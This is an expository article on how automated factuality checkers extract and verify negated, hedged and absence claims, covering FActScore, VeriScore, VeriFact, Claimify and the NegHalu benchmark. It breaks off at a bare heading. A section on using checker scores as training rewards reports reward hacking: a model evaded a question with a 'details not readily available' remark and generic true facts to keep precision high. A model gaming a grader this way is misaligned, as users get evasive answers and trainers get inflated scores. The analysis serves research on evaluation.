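# Negation, uncertainty and absence claims in automated factuality checking

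## What factuality checkers do and which statements give them trouble

A factuality checker is a program that estimates how much of a text, usually a long answer from a language model, is true. Such programs exist because checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), hiring freelancers to check short biographies against Wikipedia cost about $4 per biography.

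Most checkers cut the text into short claims, look for evidence on each one and report the share that the evidence supports. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the decompose-decontextualize-verify pipeline in *VeriFact*. It goes back to three tools: FActScore, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei and colleagues, 2024) and VeriScore. Researchers first used the scores to compare models and now also use them to train models, so a checker's mistakes can affect what a model learns to write.

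### From a biography to a score

Suppose a language model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ilse Marand was a botanist from Riga. She studied in Vienna, took her doctorate in 1936 and discovered two species of moss."

The extractor, usually a prompted language model, turns these two sentences into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact. Here there are five: Marand was a botanist, she came from Riga, she studied in Vienna, she took her doctorate in 1936, and she discovered two species of moss. It is not always obvious where one claim ends and the next begins. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to extract claims, and their human experts split its claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

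Each claim then has to make sense alone, because the next component will receive it without the rest of the text. Replacing "she" with "Ilse Marand" is easier than supplying other missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the extractor writes only that Smith supports government regulation, a search may find him opposing it in health care, and the checker would then mark a correct sentence as false. They treat missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict.

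The checker then gathers evidence. FActScore's automatic version takes five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.

The verifier, again usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. FActScore's prompt consists of the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?". Say the encyclopedia article on Marand confirms that she was a botanist, that she came from Riga and that she studied in Vienna. It dates her doctorate to 1938 and contains nothing about moss. Three of the five claims have support. The score, factual precision, is the number of supported claims S divided by the number of extracted claims N:

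S / N = 3 / 5 = 0.6

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over many prompts, excluding those the model declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, with humans doing the checking.

### When the evidence is silent

The article contradicts one of Marand's two failed claims, the date of the doctorate. It neither supports nor contradicts the other, about the moss, which may well be true.

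FActScore's annotators chose between Supported, Not-supported and Irrelevant, and Not-supported covers both contradiction and lack of evidence. SAFE filters out claims it classifies as irrelevant and labels the rest Supported or Not Supported. *FactAlign* (2024), a training method built on SAFE, compares its own evaluator with SAFE using the counts of these two labels.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) initially sorted claims into three groups. A claim is supported when the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, and contradicted when the evidence goes against some part and nothing backs that part. It is inconclusive when some part has neither support nor contradiction, or has both. Three annotators labelled 320 claims and found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (about 42%). Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged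 the last two groups into a single label, unsupported. About 94% of the "unsupported" claims in that sample were therefore inconclusive rather than contradicted. VeriFact kept three verdicts: Supported, Contradicted and Undecided.

The choice changes the number. A checker that set the moss claim aside as undecided would give the biography 3/4 instead of 3/5.

How often a checker finds no evidence about a claim depends heavily on which source it searches. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored biographies with VeriScore, then rechecked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims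 by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of the claims it rejected, so a rejection from this kind of checker is weak evidence that a claim is false.

### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it writes. In a common version, the model in training (the policy) writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader (the whole system that turns a text into a factuality score) scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used four answers per prompt and a rebuilt version of the VeriScore checker that scored an answer in under five seconds instead of about two minutes. Their reward starts from factual precision and can add terms for detail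 and relevance.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) credits small checking models with making it cheap enough to score each statement and use the scores as a training reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training includes a penalty based on verifying atomic claims.

This loop never checks outputs directly against the truth, so the policy moves toward whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which is stricter because it requires that optimizing the stand-in reward lead to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true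 reward. They showed that, across all policies that choose their outputs with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless for training. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. The looser, informal definition is more useful for factuality, because a policy can raise its score without becoming any more or less truthful.

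In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The response had high precision but left the question mostly unanswered. Such blatant cases are easy to spot by reading the responses, but a training curve hides them because, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, real improvement and growing exploitation of the verifier's errors can raise the reward at the same time.

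### Five things a text can do with one fact

Marand's biography contains only affirmative statements, but a text can address a single question, such as whether she studied in Paris, in five ways.

| What the text does | Example | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms | Marand studied in Paris. | One source that places her there as a student | A source that rules Paris out |
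| Denies (a negated claim) | Marand did not study in Paris. | A source that rules Paris out | One source that places her there as a student |
| Says that nothing of the kind exists (an absence claim) | Marand never studied at any university. | An explicit statement, or a complete account of her education | A single enrolment anywhere |
| Hedges (a hedged claim) | Marand may have studied in Paris. | Evidence that leaves the matter open | Evidence that rules Paris out, and arguably evidence that proves it |
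| Leaves it out (an omission) | No mention of her education | Nothing to check | A list of what the text should have covered |

The factuality-checking pipeline was designed for affirmative statements. The extractor copies the statement as a claim, the claim makes a good search query, and one passage is enough to check it.

The extraction step has to preserve the "not" in the denial, which depends partly on how the prompt is worded. The denial then needs a different kind of evidence than a positive claim does. Encyclopedias rarely list the cities where somebody did not study, so the verifier usually has to infer the denial from a positive statement. Whether it can do so depends on the kind of fact. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of birthplaces. Everyone has exactly one, so birth in France rules out birth in Italy. But people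 can attend more than one university, so an article that says Marand studied in Vienna does not rule out a year in Paris. Sometimes a source states the denial directly, which makes it easy to verify. Among the claims that VeriScore accepted, Song and colleagues list "Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised until much later", which matched a search snippet that used nearly the same words and gave the year as 1962.

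Absence claims are harder still. Arnaout and colleagues separate "grounded" negative statements, which deny one particular fact (Bruce Willis was not born in the U.S.), from "universally negative" ones, which deny every fact of a certain type (Leonardo DiCaprio has never been married). A single wedding would refute the claim about DiCaprio, but even a large number of articles that don't mention one can't quite prove it. Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, can store universal negatives with a "no-value" marker, and by August 2021 it held 135,000 of these entries. Two properties, used mostly to record that places in Antarctica belong to no country and that works of art are not sequels, accounted for 53% of them. A checker testing the claim that a botanist had no formal education will probably not find the answer there.

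Language models readily write absence claims, often to explain why an answer has little detail. One example is the remark that details of Leon Wildes's work were not readily available. Another is in FActScore's data, where PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented" and that little information about him was available. Annotators labeled the sentence Not-supported, and Min and colleagues classed it as an irrelevant fact that came from a search error. That may correctly describe what went wrong, but it doesn't establish what evidence would have justified a Supported label.

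A hedged claim such as "Marand may have studied in Paris" conveys both where Marand may have studied and how certain that is. If the verifier finds Marand's name in a university register, the evidence fits the content of the claim but removes the reason for doubt. If it finds nothing, a careful reader might call the hedge appropriate, while a verifier that looks for matching text has nothing to match. FActScore's definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, but with hedged claims even people can disagree about this. One disagreement between VeriScore's human annotators was over a claim that used "can" and evidence that used "could".

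An omission never enters the pipeline, so it changes neither S nor N. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. VeriScore tries to discourage answers with few claims by combining precision with a recall term, S/K capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in different models' answers in the same domain. This term depends only on the number of supported claims, so a biography that omits Paris but mentions two more mosses scores no lower if the claims about the mosses are supported. Liu and colleagues built lists of reference facts for each question so that specific omissions can be detected.

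### Two readings of silence

A verifier needs a rule for claims that its source doesn't cover. Database researchers have argued over this problem since the 1970s. The closed-world reading treats whatever a source does not list as false, while the open-world reading treats it as unknown.

Each reading suits a different kind of database. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) gives the example of a flight table: if it contains no flight from the USA to Belgium, a traveller can assume that none exists. That assumption is unsafe for general reference works. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes a database with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Unless the database names another composer for the anthem of Vanuatu, the answer to whether Dylan wrote it has to be "maybe", however unlikely that seems. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) uses a missing link between Leonard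 Nimoy and *Star Wars*. The closed-world reading correctly concludes that Nimoy was not in the film, but it would also wrongly exclude many minor actors, because databases sometimes list only the main cast.

The local closed-world reading is a compromise that treats silence as "no" only for the kinds of fact that a source is known to cover completely. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a record showing that a piece of software passed its tests, but with no entry on whether anyone approved its release. The same record means that the software has no approval if approvals are recorded completely, but leaves the question open if they are not.

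FActScore's human annotators switched between these readings. In a sample of 30 Not-supported claims from PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues classed 7 as page-level contradictions, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it should have if it were true. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), though neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Such an omission is decent evidence against a notable film credit. It is much weaker evidence against another of the claims, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, since a page can easily leave out somebody's donations. In a separate check of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, Min and colleagues found support for 3 elsewhere on the web.

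The merged label "unsupported" matches neither the closed-world nor the open-world reading. Suppose a source contains nothing about Marand's studies, and one biography claims that she studied in Paris while another claims that she did not. Under a closed-world reading, the first claim is false and the second is true, while under an open-world reading both are unknown. A checker that strictly requires evidence marks both unsupported. Each claim then lowers its biography's precision as much as a false claim would, even though one of the two must be true.

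Anyone who builds or judges a grader needs to know whether it correctly scores text that truthfully denies something, reports that nothing exists, admits doubt or leaves a matter out. If it does not, they also need to know what a policy trained on its scores will learn to assert and what it will stop mentioning.

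## Extracting claims without losing the negation

The verifier doesn't have access to the original text, so it can't correct the extractor's mistakes. If the extractor turns "Marand did not study in Paris" into "Marand studied in Paris", even a perfect verifier will only judge correctly a claim that the original text denies.

### Six errors in one true sentence

Suppose the biography of Ilse Marand continues, "Except for one term in Riga, Marand taught neither botany nor chemistry, and she may have given up research in 1940." Suppose also that a biographical dictionary gives a complete list of her posts, and the only teaching job on it is one term of botany in Riga. The dictionary adds that historians disagree about whether she continued her research after 1940. The biography's sentence is then true, and its hedge is appropriate.

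A faithful extractor writes three claims: apart from one term in Riga, Marand did not teach botany; apart from one term in Riga, she did not teach chemistry; and she may have given up research in 1940. An error-free verifier accepts all three. The table shows the same verifier's results after various extraction errors.

| Error | What the extractor writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the negating word | Marand taught chemistry. | Contradicted |
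| Drops the exception | Marand did not teach botany. | Contradicted |
| Attaches the negation to the wrong part | Marand did not teach in Riga. | Contradicted |
| Removes the hedge | Marand gave up research in 1940. | Undecided |
| Misreads "neither ... nor" as "not both" | Apart from one term in Riga, Marand did not teach both botany and chemistry. | Supported, but weaker than the original |
| Discards the sentence as uncheckable | Nothing | None |

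The rest of the biography had three supported claims out of five, a score of 0.6. If the extractor gets all three claims in the new sentence right, the score rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If it gets one of them wrong, the score is 5/8, or 0.625. If it discards the sentence, the score stays at 0.6, and the model gets no credit for three correct statements.

How much one error matters depends on how the grader combines its verdicts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a checker called HallDetect that flags a whole answer if the evidence against any single claim equals or outweighs the evidence for it. One lost "not" can therefore cause HallDetect to flag an otherwise accurate answer.

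The same errors can also let false statements pass. If Marand had taught chemistry for twenty years in Vienna, the biography's denial would be false, but an extractor that dropped the negation would produce "Marand taught chemistry", which the verifier would accept. The "not both" version would pass too, because it rules out only the combination of the two subjects. Discarding a false denial can also hide it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer's claims with a checklist of verified facts and marks each fact as consistent, contradictory or missing. If the extractor discards a false denial of a listed fact, that fact counts as missing, and the reward's penalty for contradictions doesn't apply.

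Misplaced negation is a problem in business documents. *AWARE-FX* (2026) measures how companies report financial hedging, which is protection against exchange-rate swings. A company may write that a contract "does not qualify for hedge accounting". This denies only a bookkeeping status, and the company may well hold the protection. The system uses fifteen rules to separate such cases from plain statements of non-use. A program that ignores negation counts non-users as users, and one that reads every negative as non-use misses real contracts.

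Liu and colleagues measured how often extraction loses conditions, a problem similar to losing exceptions. They ran SAFE's extractor on answers to 14 prompts, and four annotators checked the 451 extracted claims and judged 12.68% incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims (51%) had lost a condition. One answer predicted that the gold price could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, and the extractor kept the fall but dropped the "if". In a second set of answers, chosen because it had many such problems, Liu and colleagues repaired the incomplete claims by hand and verified them again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of them. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose, so in that sample the missing context had mostly made the answers look more accurate than they were.

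### The instructions in four published extractors

Four published designs differ in what they tell the model about negatives, hedges and missing information.

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, has three stages. The first keeps sentences that contain something checkable and trims away the rest, the second resolves ambiguous wording, and the third writes the claims. VeriFact starts with claims from SAFE's method, uses three language models to look for missing context, and then repairs the claims that at least one model flags. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single extraction prompt to compute a VeriScore reward and to evaluate long answers. Its proposed binary reward has no extraction step, because the verifier looks for contradictions in the whole answer at once. HallDetect's prompt tells the model to copy each claim exactly as written.

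| Extractor | Negated statements | Hedged statements | Statements that information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | No rule, but worked examples that preserve a denial and an exclusion | Speculation is uncheckable | Uncheckable |
| VeriFact (repair prompts) | No rule for "not"; a repair for a lost "unless" | No rule for "may"; a repair for a lost "if" | No rule |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | No rule | Extract the underlying association | No rule |
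| HallDetect | Only the general instruction to copy | Only the general instruction to copy | Only the general instruction to copy |

Claimify's rule on missing information covers any sentence "about a lack of information", such as one saying that a dataset does not contain information about some topic. The rule is reasonable for a chatbot's apology that its search found nothing, since a fact-checker can't easily rerun the search. But "No trial has tested this drug in children" is also, in a sense, about a lack of information, and it is a specific claim that a single trial would refute. The prompt gives no way to tell these cases apart, so the outcome depends on the model.

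Claimify relies on examples to handle ordinary denials. In one, a sentence about sustainability leaders "like Jane" who do not work directly for a corporation becomes a claim that keeps the "not". Another keeps an exclusion: "Some experts excluding John Smith highlight AI's risks in healthcare". A third, meant to show how to add context in square brackets, turns "Other agencies decreased their deficit" into a claim that they increased it. This looks like a slip, and its effect on the model's output is unknown, but it shows how easily a careful reader can miss a reversal when the rest of the sentence is intact.

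Negation can also make a sentence ambiguous. "All of the samples did not come from Riga" might mean that none did or that some did not. Claimify discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, even when other parts of the sentence are clear. None of the six worked examples for that stage involves the scope of a "not".

#### Hedges

The prompts differ most on hedges. Metropolitansky and Larson give "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence with nothing to verify. In one of their sample outputs, Claimify kept the claim that human activities threaten certain organisms but deleted the statement that these organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". However, it keeps attributed forecasts. It leaves unchanged a sentence in which some economists expect production costs to double immediately and others expect a gradual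 rise, presumably because a checker can look up what economists have said. By this logic, Claimify would probably drop the remark that Marand may have given up research but keep it if the biography attributed it to historians.

Chen, Asai and colleagues instruct the model to extract "the factual association" behind "may be", "might be" and "could be", provided that documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports support it. The same prompt also asks for claims exactly as stated, so the model has to reconcile the two instructions. If it follows the hedging instruction, "Marand may have given up research in 1940" becomes "Marand gave up research in 1940". A hedged answer and an overconfident one would then produce the same claim and receive the same score.

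HallDetect's copying rule should preserve the "may" if the small extraction model follows it. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested three of these models with seven to nine billion parameters, each parameter compressed to four bits so that the models could run on a consumer graphics card. They acknowledge that such extractors can omit or distort statements.

#### Lists, exceptions and "neither ... nor"

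Chen, Asai and colleagues tell the extractor to split sentences that join different facts with "and" or "or". This works for "Marand taught botany and chemistry". With "neither botany nor chemistry", the extractor has to split the sentence and also repeat the negation in both halves. With "did not teach both botany and chemistry", it should not split at all, because the sentence leaves open that she taught one of them. In symbols, where A and B stand for the two affirmative statements:

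neither A nor B = (not A) and (not B)

not both A and B = (not A) or (not B)

Only the first can be split into two standalone claims. An affirmative "or" causes the same problem, since "she studied in Vienna or Graz" doesn't establish which city. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of companies that must spend 2% of their profits on carbon credits, renewable energy projects or reforestation, and they keep the three options together in one claim.

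Verbatim copying doesn't solve the problem, because splitting "taught neither botany nor chemistry" into two standalone sentences requires rewording it. If the extractor copies the phrase whole, the verifier receives two denials in one claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the checker accepts this kind of multipart claim on evidence for only part of it. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims per answer, so it will miss some statements in a long answer, whether affirmative or negative.

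VeriFact comes closest to handling exceptions. Liu and colleagues look for relations that SAFE's extractor has lost, using definitions from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts that linguists annotated for how statements connect. The definitions cover negative conditions ("Profits may remain low unless the Fed eases rates"), exceptions ("except some Japanese firms") and concessions ("even though"). But VeriFact adds a missing claim only if the relation concerns time or contingency. That covers "unless", which is a contingency relation, but not "except" or "even though", which belong to other classes. Liu and colleagues considered all four main classes and found that the important facts were mostly in time and contingency.

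VeriFact's other check, which looks for claims that can't stand alone, might still catch an exception, although its listed types are unclear references, missing comparisons, and missing conditions or sources. VeriFact could likewise miss a dropped "not". Matching the words of the answer against the extracted claims can reveal the omission, but the next prompt is for identifying which discourse relation the missing words express, and "not" by itself expresses none.

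### Why entities have no place for "not"

Some graders, including one used in a reward-training pipeline, extract entities such as names, dates and numbers instead of claims. Entities are short and easy to locate in the text, and a wrong date is a clear error. But the method loses polarity even when the extraction is correct. "Marand studied in Paris in 1934" and "Marand did not study in Paris in 1934" both produce the list Marand, Paris, 1934, so a checker that has only the list can't distinguish the two sentences.

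Extracting names, dates and numbers works even less well for absence claims. "There was no such study" contains none of these, so there is nothing to extract. "No trial has tested this drug in children" may yield the name of the drug, but confirming that the drug exists doesn't show whether anyone has tested it in children. Claim extraction can at least take the whole sentence as its unit, although a particular prompt may still discard it.

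A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marand, studied in, Paris). It has no slot for negation, so the extractor must write the negation into the relation, as in "did not study in", or the designer must add a separate field. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical answers, stores claims as triples, and one of its errors shows how awkwardly some sentences fit this format. The source sentence described ibuprofen as an anti-inflammatory drug that can cause bleeding and is unsuitable for people with renal failure. The extractor put all three facts into one triple, so the warning about renal failure became part of the object.

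### What the evaluations measured

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four with GPT-4o. They judged the extracted claims on three criteria. Entailment means that if the sentence is true, the claim must be true. Coverage means the claims include everything checkable in the sentence and leave out the rest. Decontextualization means a claim keeps the context needed to check it correctly.

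| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable elements captured | Coverage F1 | Acceptable context (Google search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 86.3% | 78.4% |

(F1 combines the share of checkable elements captured with the share of captured elements that were checkable. DnD is an extractor that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.)

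Checking entailment should catch most of the errors in Marand's sentence, because a claim that has lost its "not", its exception or its hedge no longer follows from the text. Claimify's 99% entailment rate is therefore encouraging, but it is an average over all claims, with no breakdown by polarity. About 124 of the 12,406 claims failed the test. If one claim in twenty were a denial, there would be about 620 denials, and if all the failures were among them, the error rate for denials would be 20%. The true rate is probably much lower, but the published average can't rule this out.

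The judge also adds uncertainty. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 of GPT-4o's entailment verdicts by hand, 20 for each extractor, and disagreed with five. In three of those, GPT-4o had wrongly passed a claim. The sample is small, but three in 80 is nearly 4%, more than the failure rate reported for Claimify.

Entailment also can't detect a claim that is too weak. "Not both" follows from "neither", so it passes, and only the coverage test could reveal that something is missing. But the coverage test relies on annotators' decisions about which sentences contain a factual claim, and the annotators had instructions to exclude speculation and remarks about the model's inability to answer, such as "The search results did not find any indication of X". Claimify gets credit for a correct decision when it discards such a sentence, so the test can't show whether the rule it shares with the annotators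 is a good one.

Liu and colleagues tested VeriFact on answers where incomplete claims were common. GPT-4o labeled 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 70.4% for FActScore. VeriFact also covered 87.1% of the claims human annotators had written, while SAFE covered 77.5%. The older methods ran on GPT-3.5, so some of the gap may come from the difference in models. These results don't separate affirmative from negated claims.

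Newer models extract better overall. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, reports an F1 of 0.707 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 0.895 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the difference was in recall, so the small model mainly missed claims rather than inventing them. The benchmark still used Qwen3-4B, partly because extraction is the high-volume step, where cost and rate limits matter most. The same constraints apply to a grader that has to score thousands of answers during training, so the weaknesses of small extractors will still matter even if the best models rarely drop a "not".

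### Clinical notes

Clinical notes are an obvious place to look for measurements of lost negation, because doctors routinely record the absence of symptoms and findings they checked for. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) used four language models to split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into short claims. They measured precision as the share of claims that follow from the note, and recall as the share of the note's sentences that follow from the claims.

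GPT-4o reached 98.5% precision and 78.7% recall on notes about medical procedures, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reached 84.2% and 49.4%. Some models produced up to 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others. GPT-4o also judged the claims, including its own. It found 96% of the entailments that clinical experts had labeled, and 86% of the pairs it accepted were correct according to those labels.

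Medical experts then reviewed a sample of 20 notes. Only one decomposition in twenty captured everything in its note. The reviewers judged all of GPT-4o's individual claims correct, compared with 45% of Llama 3 8B's, so the better model's main problem in this study was leaving things out. The type of omission matters because a missing "no fever" and a missing "fever" both lower recall, but a grader that mostly loses the first kind would treat denials as if nobody had written them. Munnangi and colleagues rated correctness, completeness, independence and atomicity. A reversed or missing negative would count under the first two but would not be tallied separately. They also found that RadGraph F1, a score based on clinical entities, did not correlate well with the experts' judgments of factuality.

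MedRAGChecker includes a smaller manual review of 50 sets of extracted claims. Of these, 12 split a single fact into redundant pieces, 8 merged several facts, and 3 contained a claim that was not in the answer. Lost negation is not one of the categories, which could mean that the reviewers found no cases or that they weren't looking for any.

No general-domain study appears to have measured a claim extractor's errors separately for affirmative, negated and hedged sentences. The closest equivalent is from image search, where *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) tests NegSplit, a tool that separates what a caption affirms from what it denies. Of the 400 captions tested, 56 are purely affirmative, 45 contain only a negation, and 299 mix the two. The evaluation compares the extracted words with hand-annotated ones by their position in the caption, so it can detect negations attached to the wrong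 object. However, captions are short, and finding the right picture tolerates more extraction errors than judging whether a biography is true. In a separate test with 120 search queries, retrieval was not systematically worse with NegSplit's output than with the human annotations, but the sample was too small to show that the two were equally good.

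## Checking a negated claim against evidence

If the extractor keeps the "not", the verifier might check the claim "Marand did not study in Paris" against a dictionary entry about her. An entry saying she spent all her student years in Vienna supports the claim, and one saying she studied at the Sorbonne in 1931 contradicts it. An entry that doesn't mention her studies raises the separate question of when missing evidence shows that something is absent.

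The right verdict on a denial follows from the verdict on the matching affirmative claim. If A stands for "Marand studied in Paris", then:

evidence contradicts A → it supports "not A"

evidence supports A → it contradicts "not A"

evidence leaves A open → it leaves "not A" open

Judging "not A" by reversing the verdict on A requires three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and no evidence. FActScore and VeriScore merge the last two into one label, so a rejection of A isn't enough to determine whether "not A" is supported. The "not" must also apply to the whole claim.

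A language model reads the claim and the evidence together and produces a verdict without explicitly applying this rule. It can misread the "not" in two main ways.

| Verifier | Verdict on a true denial | Verdict on a false denial |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the "not" correctly | Supported | Contradicted |
| Ignores the "not" | Contradicted | Supported |
| Takes "not" as a sign of falsehood | Contradicted | Contradicted |

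Both faulty verifiers reject true denials, so only tests with false denials can distinguish them. Either fault would affect a lot of text. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 9% to 32% of sentences in English text collections contain a negation.

### NegHalu

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested this directly with a dataset called NegHalu. They started from three benchmarks that test whether a model can detect hallucinations, meaning content that conflicts with a given source or known facts. HaluEval covers answers to questions, dialogue and summaries. BamBoo contains statements about long documents, and SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio contains sentences from biographies that GPT-3 wrote.

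GPT-4o received each text with its source and label, and had to add "not" exactly once so that the label changed. For example, one source lists Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as the stars of the film *The Messenger*, so adding "not" turned the hallucinated answer "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" into the faithful statement "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen". The same edit turned a true remark that FC Bayern Munich play football into a false denial.

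This produced 6,257 pairs. GPT-4o then checked each pair three times, with a different amount of randomness each time, for whether the new text reversed the meaning and whether the new label was right. Seo and colleagues kept only the pairs that passed both checks in all three runs. They also balanced the labels in HaluEval and the biographies, which left 1,950 pairs: 1,200 from HaluEval, 288 from BamBoo and 462 from the biographies. They read all of these and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

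The four models tested have between four and eight billion parameters. The prompt included two worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first on the original texts and then on the negated ones.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
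| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Half of the texts in these tests are faithful, so random guessing would score 50%. Only one of the sixteen scores on negated text is above 52%. Llama-2 was already at chance on two of the three HaluEval tasks before negation was added, and it fell to chance on the third, though Seo and colleagues describe it as robust to negation on HaluEval.

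These models weren't simply ignoring the "not". A model that ignored it would give both versions of a text the same verdict. Because negation always flips the correct label, that model's accuracy on the negated texts would be 100% minus its accuracy on the originals. On dialogue, Llama-3-8B would have dropped from 78.3% to 21.7%. It scored 45%, much closer to the 50% it would have got by calling every negated text a hallucination.

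Of HaluEval's 1,200 negated texts, 600 are hallucinations and 600 are faithful. Mistral-7B caught 578 of the hallucinations but accepted only 39 of the faithful texts. Qwen3-4B accepted 37 of the faithful texts, Llama-2-7B accepted 78, and Llama-3-8B accepted 186. On the biographies, Llama-3-8B labelled 36% of the original sentences and 89% of the negated ones as hallucinated, although the true share was half in both sets.

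Seo and colleagues report that after negation, correct "hallucinated" verdicts on HaluEval rose by 21% and correct "faithful" verdicts fell by 74.8%. The exact size of that shift is doubtful because their verdict counts for the original texts, unlike those for the negated texts, don't match the accuracies they report.

### What the inserted "not" measures

Some of the negated texts are sentences nobody would write. In the Bayern example, the speaker now claims to know little about the team except that "they do not play football and are based out of Germany". People usually deny something because somebody might have believed it, but inserting "not" mechanically doesn't take this into account. It can also produce a true statement that is a bad answer. For example, "not Michael Sheen" doesn't help someone who asked which male actor starred in *The Messenger*. A model may flag this reply because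 it is unhelpful rather than false.

A more serious problem is that a denial can be labelled faithful even when the source doesn't establish it. The source says that *The Messenger* starred Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole, but it doesn't say that nobody else did. The denial about Michael Sheen is faithful only under a closed-world reading, which assumes the cast list is complete. A strict verifier would call it undecided, and if it had to choose between "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", it might well choose "hallucinated". False denials don't have this problem, since the source contradicts them. Strictness alone would therefore produce some of the apparent bias against "not". Nobody has counted how many of the 600 faithful texts depend on a closed-world reading, so Mistral's 39 out of 600 can't yet serve as an estimate of how often it misreads a denial.

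BamBoo's results need a different correction because Seo and colleagues did not balance the labels and scored it with F1, which here combines precision and recall for the "faithful" label. Their recall figures imply that 91 of the 152 summary statements were faithful before negation and 61 afterwards. A program that labelled every statement faithful would therefore have dropped from an F1 of 75 to 57. Llama-3-8B dropped only slightly more, from 73 to 52. Qwen3-4B dropped from 78 to 30, which is more than the change in labels can explain.

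Seo and colleagues also tested other kinds of negation by replacing about a tenth of the HaluEval items with ones that used implicit negation ("hardly", "fails to") or negative prefixes and suffixes ("impossible", "useless"). Llama-3-8B's accuracy on negated answers to questions fell by another ten points, to 45.3%. Changing a tenth of the items could lower accuracy by at most ten points, so every replacement would have had to turn a right verdict into a wrong one. That seems unlikely enough that the experiment needs repeating. Llama-2-7B improved on dialogue and summaries with the same mixture.

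NegHalu is good evidence that small models give unreliable verdicts on text with an added "not", but weaker evidence about why they do. Seo and colleagues lacked the hardware to run large models, so NegHalu has no results for them.

### Examples, reasoning and editing

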